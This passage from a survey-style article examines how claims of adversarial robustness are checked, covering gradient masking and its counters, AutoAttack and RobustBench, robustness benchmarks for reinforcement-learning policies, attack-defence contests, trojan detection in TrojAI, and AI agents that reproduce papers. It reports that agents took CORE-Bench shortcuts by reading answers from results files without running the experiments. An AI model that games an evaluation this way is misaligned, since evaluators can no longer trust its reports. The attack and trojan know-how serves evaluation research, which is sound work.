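The signed record also shows how many runs took place under the tool, including failed ones. That could expose an uneven search, such as the imaginary team's 80 attackers for its own method and five for SA-RL. Keita and Homan concede that an author could still make extra runs without the tool, and that someone who controls the operating system can feed the tool false readings. They argue that fabrication would at least require real computation or a technical attack, whereas today it requires only a text editor.

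Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will ever force everyone to release code, so they look for checks that work without it. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, the model's outputs, and the script that scores those outputs. Reviewers would compare the logs with the paper and rerun the script. The conference would then publish a rating, such as "consistent with paper" or "inconclusive". In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about five minutes and a long one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

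The two papers disagree about logs, though neither cites the other. Keita and Homan reject ordinary logs as evidence because authors control what goes into them. Hicsonmez and colleagues rely on such logs, and accept that authors could forge the output files too. They expect the checks to catch honest mistakes and make fraud riskier. The better choice depends on whether honest mistakes or fraud are more common. Raff rarely suspected false results in the papers he could not replicate, and blamed unclear or missing details. If that holds more widely, the simpler checks used by Hicsonmez and colleagues would provide most of the benefit with less effort.

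Neither proposal resolves the main difficulty with robustness scores. A reviewer can compare a classifier's outputs with correct labels, but an agent's return comes from the simulator, so recomputing an average from a file of returns checks only the arithmetic. A signed record is stronger evidence that the episodes took place, but it does not show that the attack was strong. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their method does not show that an experiment was well designed.

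### Costs for small groups and companies

Thorough checking takes a lot of work. The 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues took about eight person-years, or roughly 20 working hours per paper. Gundersen and colleagues completed every experiment for only three of their 22 articles. Reviewers cannot check thousands of submissions this thoroughly, which is the best argument for lighter checks.

Recording a run takes authors little work, even in a small group. Preparing polished code takes longer, and a small group may have nobody to maintain it. Hicsonmez and colleagues do not accept lack of time as an excuse, because untidy software may mean untidy results. It would be fairer to ask authors to release the code they ran, however untidy, and to ask reviewers not to mark them down for its style. The greatest burden is additional computation. If signed records reveal how many attackers each team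 trained, reviewers may start to favour teams that can train thousands. A small group should be able to publish a modest search if it limits its claims accordingly.

Companies also object that their code or data is secret. In 2019 authors from industry were less likely than academics to provide code at submission, but most reported providing it by the final deadline, so secrecy was less of a barrier than companies suggest. For the remaining cases, Keita and Homan propose recording only the final scores, times, software versions and seeds. Hicsonmez and colleagues would let authors withhold material if they justify doing so, and describe a common compromise in which a company releases the trained model and the code to run it, but not the training code.

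Releasing the model helps outsiders test a robustness claim much more than the minimal record does, because they can train new attackers against the model. If the company cannot release the weights, it could let outsiders run the model many times, which is enough for an attack such as SA-RL.

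## How far can a shared benchmark settle a robustness claim?

Neither released code nor a signed record shows that an attack was strong. Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem first. They built a shared benchmark that runs the same attacks on every defence and lists the results in a public table.

### Defences that hid their gradients

An image classifier scores every possible label and picks the highest-scoring one. Its *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can appear robust just by making the gradient useless. This is called *gradient masking*, and it leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before for an attacker who finds effective pixel changes another way.

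Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven of them masked their gradients, in one of three ways, and each way has a counter:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient as if the rounding were absent.
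- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence transforms the image at random, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a long loop of computation before it classifies the image. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables and avoids differentiating through the loop.

With these methods Athalye and colleagues broke six defences completely and one partly. Theirs were *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. They also listed five signs of masking:

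1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
3. An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images.
4. Random search finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Researchers began to accept a defence as robust if it showed none of the listed signs of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these signs don't cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

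Telling authors to attack their own defences adaptively did not solve the problem either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose authors had all tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

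### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weaker test can be run automatically. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of projected gradient descent that starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and then restarts from the best point so far.

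One of these two also fixes a flaw in the usual loss. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a score of 5 and the runner-up 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the runner-up. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision, but the runner-up's probability becomes e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer in single precision stores as zero. The gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein instead use the loss

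−(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the right label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong ones, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommended it as a "minimal test" for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

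*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a leaderboard. It accepts only classifiers that have non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack works reliably on the others. Entrants share their checkpoints, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved.

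The program also flags a model when Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is the second sign of masking. The model that prompted this rule had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%.

In April 2026 the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, listed 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. The best had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and four had 1.35% or less. The results for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, have changed little. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for an early version in 2018, and the leaderboard lists 44%.

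Scores in the second column have changed which defence ranks first. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack that approximates the gradient, the 2018 remedy for shattered gradients, lowered its score to 73.10%. MeanSparse also lost first place in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where its score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The automatic flag had not marked either entry.

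Stronger attacks lowered 16 of the 98 CIFAR-10 scores, but only four by more than one percentage point. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for the kind of classifier that RobustBench accepts. For the other 82 models, the two columns are identical, and the table doesn't show whether stronger attacks failed or nobody tried any.

A correction also helps only readers who look at the column that contains it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks models by AutoAttack score and so still names MeanSparse the most robust, at 75.28%. Studies can also change the evaluation protocol. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves time by omitting one of the four attacks and cutting the steps from 100 to 40, and its scores are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. That difference does no harm in a table where every model is evaluated the same way, but it is larger than the gap between fourth and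 fifth place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

### Why policies are harder to benchmark

AutoAttack needs no training, so the same program can attack any classifier within hours. The strongest attacks on policies are trained policies, and evaluators must train new ones for every victim, which can take hundreds of CPU-hours. There is also no agreed amount of effort for an evaluation. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per victim and cite earlier evaluations with 30, 50 or 216.

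A benchmark could prescribe the number of attackers and their settings, but an agent's ranking could still depend on the algorithm used to train those attackers. The SA-PPO agent on Walker2d withstood attackers from about seventy PPO training runs and then failed against attackers from four SAC runs, so a benchmark that prescribed PPO would have ranked it highly.

Attacks are also harder to combine against policies than against classifiers. If two attacks each fool a classifier on a different 30% of the images, together they leave it with 40% accuracy. For policies, researchers usually report the lowest average return under any single attack, which doesn't measure the combined strength of two attackers that topple the robot in different situations. An attacker that switched between the two at the right moments might be far more damaging, but someone would have to train it as a new attacker.

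Errors also accumulate. Suppose an attack succeeds at one step in a thousand, and a single success makes the robot fall. A classifier with that record would have a robust accuracy of 99.9%, but the robot would stay upright for 1,000 steps with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the attack succeeds at one step in a hundred, the probability drops to about 0.004%. A very fragile robot could therefore get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark that measured how often the policy's action stays the same.

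An average return doesn't show when performance was lost. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, give the example of three agents that all average 10 while conditions get steadily worse. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest. They propose running a trained agent for many episodes, starting the attack halfway through, and comparing the result with a run of the same agent and seeds without the attack. In a deterministic simulator, this second run shows exactly how the agent would have performed if it had not been attacked.

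Returns have no common scale across tasks, whereas accuracy always lies between 0% and 100%. A benchmark has to rescale returns before averaging them over tasks, and the choice of reference points can create or hide differences.

RobustBench's ban on randomness would also exclude too many policies. Policies often sample their actions, and this can make them harder to attack, as in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem. Excluding random policies would make scores easier to measure but would remove some of the policies that deserve to rank first.

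### Two benchmarks for changed conditions

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) avoids trained attackers by varying physical parameters instead of what the robot sees. It provides six MuJoCo tasks with ranges for up to three parameters. For the walking robot, these are ground friction (0.1 to 4.0, normally 0.7), torso mass and thigh mass. The program runs the agent at every point on an even grid over the ranges and reports the worst result.

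Every team tests on the same grid, so another team can repeat the test without searching for anything. The result covers only conditions that are on the grid and stay constant for the whole episode, and it doesn't cover false readings.

Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return v as

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm, scores 0 and M2TD3, a robust one, scores 1. If the two reference returns are close together, the formula magnifies noise. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3 scored 1.0 ± 3.32 over ten seeds and TD3 scored 0.0 ± 2.27, so the spread within each method is larger than the gap between them. Zouitine and colleagues say plainly that such variation often prevents firm conclusions.

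RRLS can also include an adversary that acts during the episode. In one test, two robust agents each faced the adversary they had trained against. On the walking task, one agent's average return was about 3,450 and the other's was 5,170. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the agents by these returns because the adversaries had different powers.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with over 60 tasks. Users can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. The disturbance can come from random noise, an adversary, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings, and it can occur at every step or only occasionally.

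Most of their published experiments use random noise or altered surroundings. One figure caption calls Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 an "adversary attack", so readers have to check what "adversary" means in each experiment. The adversary they feature is a large language model that receives a task description, the current state and the reward, then writes a false state for the agent to see. On Ant, it harmed a PPO agent more than uniform noise from the same range did, but this is a weak test because the noise isn't chosen to harm the agent.

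Gu and colleagues also tested ATLA, the defence that trains an agent together with a learned attacker. When they moved a door and changed the height of its handle, ATLA did worse than a method designed for such changes. This doesn't contradict ATLA's published scores, which measure performance under false readings. A policy can be robust to one kind of disturbance but not another, even though a benchmark that includes many kinds can lead users to speak of "robustness" in general.

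Robust Gymnasium lets any algorithm act as the adversary, so researchers could add SA-RL or PA-AD. Schott and colleagues describe both benchmarks as young, less mature than general robustness libraries, and not yet widely adopted.

### RoAd-RL: many episodes, six agents

*RoAd-RL* is closer to RobustBench in purpose. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released it in June as a software library that combines any policy with any observation attack and any defence. Their own benchmark uses two tasks: LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, and Highway, where a car drives through traffic. For each task, they trained one agent with DQN, one with PPO and one with SAC.

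The size of the experiment follows from a few multiplications:

- Six agents, four attack settings (none and three attacks) and eight defence settings give 192 configurations.
- Each configuration has five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, three random seeds and 40 episodes per seed, which makes 600 episodes.
- In total there are 192 × 600 = 115,200 episodes.

The seeds vary only the test episodes, so all 115,200 episodes come from six checkpoints and can't show how another DQN agent trained with the same code would perform. The main results table has no error bars. It also leaves out one of the eight defence settings and all the runs without an attack, so it shows 126 of the 192 configurations.

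Mohan and colleagues summarise each configuration by the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the same area for the agent without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss. With the usual trapezoid rule and these five budgets, the return at ε = 0.05 makes up only 25% of the score, so an agent that kept its full return up to ε = 0.025 and fell to zero at 0.05 would still score 0.75. The DQN agent on LunarLander scored 0.793 under a one-step attack, which could mean a mild loss at every budget or a near-total failure at the largest. The area summarises many conditions reasonably well, but a claim about a particular ε needs the return at that ε.

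Some of the scores are as follows. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and PGD is projected gradient descent with ten steps.

| Agent | Attack | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Adversarial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, PPO | FGSM | 1.282 | 0.825 | 1.510 | −11.7 |
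| LunarLander, PPO | PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
| Highway, PPO | PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.170 |

### How to read the warning signs

The PPO agent on LunarLander appeared to improve under attack, scoring up to 1.471 with no defence. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not real robustness, because the agent was close to a random baseline to begin with. The rescaling makes the gain look large. Some defences gave this agent scores near −16.6, while the DQN agent never went below about −2.0, or roughly −550 points if its normal return matched its best in training. If PPO's lowest return was also about −550, its normal return was at most about 33. A score of 1.282 would then be a gain of nine points or less, on a task where the other two agents reached more than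 270 in training.

If the normal return had been slightly negative, dividing by it would have reversed the score, making a worse return look like an improvement. Printing the raw returns next to the ratios would remove the doubt, and leaving out agents that have not learned the task would also help. Bunzel similarly argues that papers on classifiers should compare a defended model with the best undefended ones, because a score relative to the model itself can hide a poor starting point.

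The PPO agent scored 1.000 on Highway in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, including those with the adversarial detector, which cut the SAC agent's score on the same road to 0.17. The most likely explanation is that the PPO agent takes the same actions whatever its input, for example by always keeping its lane and speed. False readings would not affect such a policy, so its scores would not show whether a defence works. A software error that kept the altered readings from reaching the network would produce the same scores. To distinguish these explanations, one quick test is to replace every reading with zeros and see whether the return changes, and another is to print the network's input before and after the attack.

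Attacks barely affected the SAC agent on Highway, yet averaging its last three readings halved its score, so it does depend on its readings. RoAd-RL limits the change to each reading for agents with discrete actions, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous actions. With 25 readings and ε = 0.05, the first rule allows a change of Euclidean length 0.05 × √25 = 0.25, and the second allows only 0.05. The SAC agent therefore faced a much smaller attack than the DQN and PPO agents at the same stated budget.

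FGSM, which takes one gradient step, harmed the DQN agents more than ten-step PGD did on both tasks. PGD's step size might explain this. In RoAd-RL each PGD step has length ε/10, so a reading reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. With seven steps up and three down, it ends at 0.4ε, whereas FGSM moves it straight to ε. Auto-PGD, whose first step is 2ε, does not have this problem. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one gradient step is enough to cross a decision boundary, but that doesn't explain why ten steps do worse.

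For classifiers, PGD doing less damage than FGSM is a sign of masked gradients. The same result is less conclusive for policies, because both attacks are designed to move the policy away from its preferred action, and the largest change of action isn't always the most harmful. Recording the loss each attack reached would show which explanation is right. If PGD reached a lower loss than FGSM, its search failed. If it reached a higher loss and the agent still kept more of its return, the attack was maximizing the wrong objective.

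### What the missing attacks leave open

RoAd-RL includes three attacks, none of them learned. Each uses the gradient to change the victim's current action, so none can lead the victim through harmless-looking steps towards a failure.

The attacks are also designed for an undefended policy, whereas the main lesson from image classification is that a defence should be tested against attacks adapted to it. RoAd-RL gives each attack the reading, the policy and a record of the budget, step and seed, but not the defence, which alters the attacked reading before it reaches the policy. Several of the defences resemble ones that Athalye and colleagues knew how to counter. Feature squeezing rounds the readings, which shatters the gradient, and Gaussian noise makes the gradient random.

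Mohan and colleagues call temporal smoothing the most reliable defence on LunarLander. It replaces each reading with the average of the last three, and it raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. An attacker who knew about the averaging could push three consecutive readings in the same direction, and the average would contain the full push. The SAC result shows that smoothing helps against an attacker who is unaware of it. The DQN agent gained only 0.012 under FGSM, and without error bars that gain could be due to chance.

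The evidence against some defences is much stronger. With the adversarial detector, the DQN agent on LunarLander scored almost the same, about −2.02, under all three attacks. The damage must come mainly from the detector, so rejecting it doesn't require a stronger attack. Anyone can install the library and repeat this test.

### Keeping a benchmark open to stronger attacks

A benchmark can make scores comparable, let other teams rerun the tests, and expose defences that fail against simple attacks. A high score does not establish robustness to an adaptive attacker, who can study the defence after the benchmark has fixed its tests. Researchers can also tune a defence until it survives the specific attacks in the benchmark. For this reason, Croce and colleagues invite adaptive attacks on RobustBench entries.

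Policies suit this arrangement in one respect, because replaying a strong attacker is far cheaper than finding it. The maintainers of a benchmark can leave the expensive search to others and check only what they find. A leaderboard for attacked policies could work like this:

1. The maintainers store several checkpoints for each defence, from different seeds, together with the observation scaling and the exact simulator version.
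2. They train a standard set of learned attackers against each checkpoint, using at least two algorithms, such as PPO and SAC. This is the entry test, as AutoAttack is for classifiers.
3. Attackers get access to the whole system, including any step that filters the readings.
4. Anyone may submit a stronger attacker. The maintainers check that it stays within ε and score it on new episodes.
5. The table shows the lowest return so far, the number and type of attackers tried, and the date of the last attempt. Readers can then tell a policy that withstood many attacks from one that nobody has attacked.
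6. The program warns users when random noise beats a gradient attack, when one step beats ten, or when a larger ε leaves the return unchanged.

The attack programs need testing as well. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many robustness tests of classifiers rely on unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their AttackBench ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions. A benchmark should also include many victim models. Croce and colleagues note that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two defended classifiers that some attacks may have become specialised to them. On one of these classifiers, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03%.

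Even an open leaderboard depends on people choosing to attack its entries. RobustML, an earlier website, collected claims about defences and left all the testing to outsiders, and Croce and colleagues report that outsiders submitted too few tests. A standard attack guarantees that every entry gets at least one serious test, but people need some reward for trying further attacks, and live contests can offer one.

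## What have competitions, reproduction challenges and AI agents found when checking claims?

A contest rewards people for breaking defences they did not build. The organisers also decide how to run the tests, which authors normally decide for themselves. They can keep the test conditions secret, run all submitted code on their own machines, and match every attack against every defence.

### The 2017 contest between attacks and defences

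Google Brain ran such a contest for image classifiers at NIPS 2017, the conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe how it worked:

1. Teams received 1,000 images for developing their entries. The organisers kept another 5,000 new images secret for the final round.
2. Teams submitted programs. An entry was a classifier, an attack that tries to cause any wrong label, or a *targeted* attack that tries to cause one particular wrong label.
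3. The organisers set a budget ε of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. An attack had 500 seconds per batch. If it changed a pixel by more than ε, the organisers' program moved the pixel back to the limit.
4. Every classifier labelled the images from every attack, and its score was its average accuracy.

Attackers could neither see nor query the classifiers they would face. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. Afterwards, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated how each defence did against the one attack that hurt it most:

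| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average score hides an almost complete failure against at least one attack. The published point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the score, so a defence that mislabelled every image from one of them would have lost only about 0.7 percentage points. An attacker outside a contest would use the attack that works. The entry in 24th place did best of the 107 when each was judged by its result against the attack that hurt it most.

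Even 53.6% is only an upper bound on that entry's worst case, because the rules kept attackers from studying it. The baseline, a model from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), shows how much access to a model can matter. The model became public after the first round, so teams could compute its gradients. The winning attack searched for changes that fooled eight classifiers at once, including this one.

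The winning defence used a trained network to remove the attacker's changes from an image before classifying it. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained this network on 14 kinds of attack. Kurakin and colleagues point out that defences of this type had already failed against attackers who knew about them.

The ranking of attacks did not last long either. Within six months of the final round, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) described an attack with an average success rate of 73.0% on three of the top defences and three other models, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack.

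A follow-up contest in 2018 tested each defence against the five best attacks, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning entry. Each defence's score was the size of the smallest change to an image that made it fail, averaged over images. A weak attack could therefore no longer raise a defence's score.

The rules of the 2017 contest would not work for attacks on policies. SA-RL and PA-AD train an attacker by running the victim many times, but the contest gave attackers no access to the victim and about five seconds per image. The winning attack already used 423 of its 500 seconds on a typical batch. A contest for robust policies would have to give attackers the victims in advance and enough time to train against them.

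### Running a power grid under attack

The best-known reinforcement-learning contest with an adversary is L2RPN ("learning to run a power network"), in which agents operate a simulated electricity grid and have to keep customers supplied without overloading the lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the 2020 edition, in which one track added an opponent that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. The opponent followed a fixed rule and did not learn. It changed the grid itself and left the agent's readings accurate, so this was not an observation attack.

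Contestants can tune an agent to an opponent that follows a fixed rule. In 2020 the opponent attacked exactly once a day, so an agent could in principle have learned that the rest of the day was safe. According to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the organisers removed this regularity by drawing the time between attacks from an exponential distribution with an average of about a day. The chance of an attack in the next hour then doesn't depend on when the last one happened. Roughly 37% of days would have no attack, and 26% would have two or more.

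The organisers also wanted the opponent to be equally aggressive towards every participant, and not so aggressive that it discouraged people from entering. These requirements are sensible for a contest, but they rule out a worst-case test, which needs a separate attacker fitted to each entry.

*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) reran top agents from two L2RPN contests, one with an opponent and one without. The agents from the contest with an opponent scored only slightly lower when the opponent was present. The score of zenghsh3, an agent from the other contest, dropped much more sharply. The paper treats this as evidence that training against an opponent helps. The evidence is thin, because zenghsh3 was the only agent from its contest in the comparison. The other agents also outscored zenghsh3 when there was no opponent, so they may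 have been better at running the grid in general.

A second track of the 2020 contest tested agents under changed conditions. Teams trained agents on five energy mixes with 10% to 30% renewable power, and the organisers tested the agents on unseen mixes within that range. A good result shows that an agent copes with new mixes within the range it trained on, but it is weak evidence that the agent would cope with a grid with 50% renewables or a real grid that differs from the simulator.

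### What a ranking can hide

Entrants can also overfit to the leaderboard. Suppose a team submits 50 equally good versions of a policy and the organisers measure each return with a standard error of 30 points. The top-scoring version will score about 67 points above its true average by luck alone. A final round with secret episodes removes this advantage, but those episodes usually come from the same simulator, so they don't reveal whether a policy exploits the simulator's quirks.

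Rankings are easier to interpret when the organisers know the right answer. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams received trained models and had to identify which contained a *trojan*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Some rounds used reinforcement-learning agents. A separate group had planted the trojans, so it could count each detector's mistakes exactly. Nobody can check a robustness score this way, because the true worst case is unknown.

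A model that passes a trojan detector may still contain a kind of trojan that the organisers never planted, and it may also be vulnerable to an ordinary observation attack. The TrojAI programme later focused more on removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that developers need defences at every stage of a model's supply chain, and that both detection and removal need more research.

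Some recent contests collect less from their entrants than the 2017 one did. According to RoCo-Spring's *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION AND IMPORTANT DATES*, teams in this computer-vision challenge at NeurIPS 2026 run the models themselves and submit predictions. This makes it easy to take part, but nobody can try a new attack on the winning model using predictions alone. The challenge also has a track for papers on robustness and failure modes.

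### The ML Reproducibility Challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) tests published papers instead of new contest entries. Joelle Pineau started it at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants choose a paper, try to reproduce its claims and write a report. The early reports came out in the journal ReScience, and since 2023 new reports have gone to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year.

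In 2026 the challenge became an official track of NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* sets out the procedure:

1. A team tests specific claims from a paper, often in new settings as well, and submits its report to TMLR. For 2026 the submission had to arrive after 20 June 2025.
2. TMLR reviews the report as it would any other paper. It had to accept the report by 30 September 2026.
3. The team nominates its report for the challenge, or a TMLR editor does.
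4. The MLRC committee checks briefly that the report suits the track, and the team presents it at the conference.

Journal publication gives researchers a reason to do reproduction work, even when it produces no new method or record score. NeurIPS states that a careful attempt that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which the teams will present in Sydney on 10 December. None of the titles mentions attacks on reinforcement-learning policies. The closest is a reproduction of FairDICE, a method that learns from recorded data how to balance several goals. One reason may be the computing time needed to reproduce such attacks. Many participants are students, and a University of Amsterdam course has used the challenge. A student team can retrain a small model during a course, but a full set of attackers for one row of a robustness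 table takes well over a thousand CPU-hours.

Two papers on the list reproduce the same fairness method, and another two examine the same work on interpretability, so readers can see whether the two teams in each pair agree. The 16 papers cannot be used to estimate what share of machine-learning results hold up, because participants choose which papers to test and TMLR then decides which reports to accept.

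MLRC gave its best-paper award to *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, in which Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AI to check a random sample of 100 experimental papers. Their program, AuditOwl, uses a language model to compare each paper's claims with its code. It found code for 87 papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them. There were only eight papers for which it found the code behind every result it traced.

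Eleven researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. The findings are therefore mostly reliable, but the check did not measure how many problems the program missed. AuditOwl might well detect that a repository has no script for training attackers, but it would have more trouble detecting that too few attackers were trained.

### Agents that rerun a paper's code

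*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind published research, with 270 tasks based on 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. At the hardest level, the agent gets the data, the code and its readme file. It has to install the right software, run the experiments and answer questions about the output. A task counts as solved only if every answer is correct.

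Scores have risen quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 26.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at the hardest level. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a corrected set of 39 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. GPT-5 reached 84.6% on the corrected set. Much of its gain may come from better *scaffolding*, the software through which a model runs commands and keeps track of its work. Another model, GPT-5.4, solved 51.3% of the tasks with the older scaffold and 94.9% with a newer one.

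Nadgir and colleagues had to correct the test because capable agents had exposed its faults. They found 15 errors and 20 shortcuts in the original 45 tasks. Many of these let an agent read the answer from a results file already in the repository, without running anything. The same could happen with a robustness paper that releases its attack results. Anyone who asks an agent to reproduce the scores should first remove the files that contain them.

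The agents got their near-perfect scores on code that works. CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site that hosts code together with everything needed to run it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias towards reproducible projects. By contrast, more than half of the artifacts from the security papers that Olszewski and colleagues examined did not run.

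Agents also help people who rerun papers. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people finished about twice as fast with an agent. The true speed-up is probably larger, because a fifth of those working alone ran out of time after three hours, while everyone with an agent finished. But the agents' confidence in their own answers was unreliable. In repeated runs they solved 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

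### Agents that rebuild a paper from its text

Rewriting a paper's code is harder than running the original. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from the ICML conference by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The papers' original authors helped break them down into 8,316 small requirements. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met. The requirements form a tree, and each paper's score is a weighted average of the marks, calculated branch by branch.

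This kind of score can look good even if the agent reproduces no results. For example, a rubric for a robustness paper might give a quarter of the marks for training the victims, a quarter for programming the attacks and half for matching the published scores. An agent that trained the victims and wrote correct code but trained weak attackers would match none of the scores and still get 50%. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a lighter version of PaperBench that never runs the code. That version could not detect a badly trained attacker, because the fault lies more in the training run and its settings than in the program.

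The best agent scored 21.0% on PaperBench when the benchmark came out in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, August 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained specifically to replicate papers. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training. Hughes notes that replication usually reveals details the original paper left out, so an agent has to form hypotheses about them and test them.

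AI agents still rarely reproduce a paper completely on the hardest tests. PaperBenchX, which UniPat AI released in October 2026, contains 93 papers from several sciences. *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the best of ten systems, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the papers (13.98%). PaperBench's 21.0% included partial credit, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents have got worse. According to the article, a number can also match the paper by accident, for example when a simulation hasn't converged.

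The same model does much better when most of the original code is provided. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, takes 48 computer-science papers with working code and deletes the part that implements the main idea. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that outperforms the deleted code. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The two tests use different papers and definitions of success, so this is not a controlled comparison. However, an agent in FrontierCS 2 has a working experiment to test its code against, unlike an agent that starts from a paper's text.

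### Thousands of reruns in one summer

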